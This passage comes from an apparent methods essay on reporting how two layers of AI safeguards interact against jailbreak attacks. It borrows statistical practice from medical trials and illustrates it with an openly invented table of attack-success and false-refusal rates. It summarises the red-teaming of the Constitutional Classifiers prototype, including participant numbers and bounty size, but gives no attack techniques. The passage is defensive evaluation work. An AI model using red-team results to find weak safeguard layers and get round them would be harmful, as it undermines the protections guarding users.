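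The most common format, in 98 of the 138 studies, was a separate effect estimate for each subgroup. The equivalent for safeguards would be to report that the second layer cuts successful attacks by 75% without the first layer and by 85% with it. A reader can calculate the log-scale interaction from this, since 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6. But the reader can't tell which layer is stronger, or whether attack success rates are 80% with neither layer, 40% with the first, 20% with the second and 6% with both, or a hundred times lower.

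More recent trials have the same problem. *Inappropriate Evaluation of Effect Modifications Based on Categorical Outcomes* (Shiroshita, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2022) examined 52 trial reports that ten leading medical journals published in 2021. At least 45 used only a relative scale to assess differences between subgroups. Of the 41 that used nonlinear regression, at least 39 relied on the product term alone, which Shiroshita and colleagues consider a mistake. Reports that cited CONSORT were no better in this small sample, so a guideline may not be enough unless reviewers enforce it.

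### Probabilities, ratios or both

Some researchers, such as Mize, would judge interactions only in probabilities, which are also needed to decide where to use a layer. The main problem with using only probabilities is that red-team tests have a high baseline rate of successful attacks. A reader who knows only that two layers together reduced this rate by 26 points less than the sum of their separate reductions can't tell how they would perform against the weaker attacks in ordinary use. This is much less of a problem if the developer publishes all four rates, because readers can then calculate the ratios.

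Ratios tend to vary less between settings than differences do, which is the argument for using only ratios. The STROBE guidance accepts this tendency but cites a study of high blood pressure and cardiovascular deaths in which a constant difference fitted better than a constant ratio. A ratio alone also doesn't show how much harm remains. Two layers with a joint relative risk of 0.075 let through 6% of attacks if the baseline is 80%, but 0.06% if it is 0.8%.

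VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting interaction on both the additive and multiplicative scales in almost all cases. Whitcomb and Naimi agree, and add that researchers should acknowledge when the two scales disagree. The best objection to reporting both is that two effective layers always interact on at least one scale, so a developer who calculates both can lead with the more flattering result. Some of the reported interactions will also have no mechanism behind them. Whitcomb and Naimi point out that if two risks add, the apparent interaction on the multiplicative scale is "strictly a mathematical artifact".

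Reporting both measures still seems best, because leaving one out hides the disagreement between them. To limit selective reporting, the developer should choose the main scale before the test, give a reason for the choice, and publish the four counts whatever the result.

### A model table

All the results in a table should come from the same version of the stack. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, and that refusals rose by only 0.38 percentage points with a later version, which refused far fewer requests than the prototype. Combining the two figures would wrongly imply that the later version went through the same red-teaming.

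The paper does describe the prototype's attackers in detail. Anthropic invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, to try to get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Without such details, readers can't tell whether a low success rate reflects strong safeguards or weak attackers.

The tables below use the worked example, with the same attacks in every condition and layers that only block. The details of the test and the false refusals are invented. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

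| | Neither layer | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Attack success rate | 80% (71 to 87) | 40% (31 to 50) | 20% (13 to 29) | 6% (3 to 12) |
| Absolute risk reduction, in points | n/a | 40 (30 to 50) | 60 (50 to 70) | 74 (65 to 83) |
| Relative risk | 1 | 0.50 (0.40 to 0.62) | 0.25 (0.17 to 0.37) | 0.075 (0.03 to 0.16) |
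| False refusals | 20 of 1,000 | 30 of 1,000 | 24 of 1,000 | 33 of 1,000 |
| False refusal rate | 2.0% (1.3 to 3.1) | 3.0% (2.1 to 4.3) | 2.4% (1.6 to 3.5) | 3.3% (2.4 to 4.6) |

The developer in this example is deciding whether to add the second layer to a product that already has the first, so the main scale is probability.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Interaction on the probability scale (main measure) | 26 points short of additive (17 to 35) |
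| Interaction on the log scale | Ratio of 0.60 (0.33 to 1.09) |
| Interaction on the logistic scale | Ratio of 1.53 (0.76 to 3.09) |
| Attacker type | Fixed set of 100 jailbreaks, written against the undefended model and not adapted to either layer |
| Attempt budget | One attempt per jailbreak in each condition |
| Grader | One model from outside the stack, with human checks on a sample and no information about which layers were on |
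| Harmless requests | The same 1,000 requests from ordinary use in each condition |
| Separate adaptive test of both layers | Five experienced testers, 200 hours in total, no universal jailbreak found; the upper bound is about one per 67 hours if the rate of discovery is constant |
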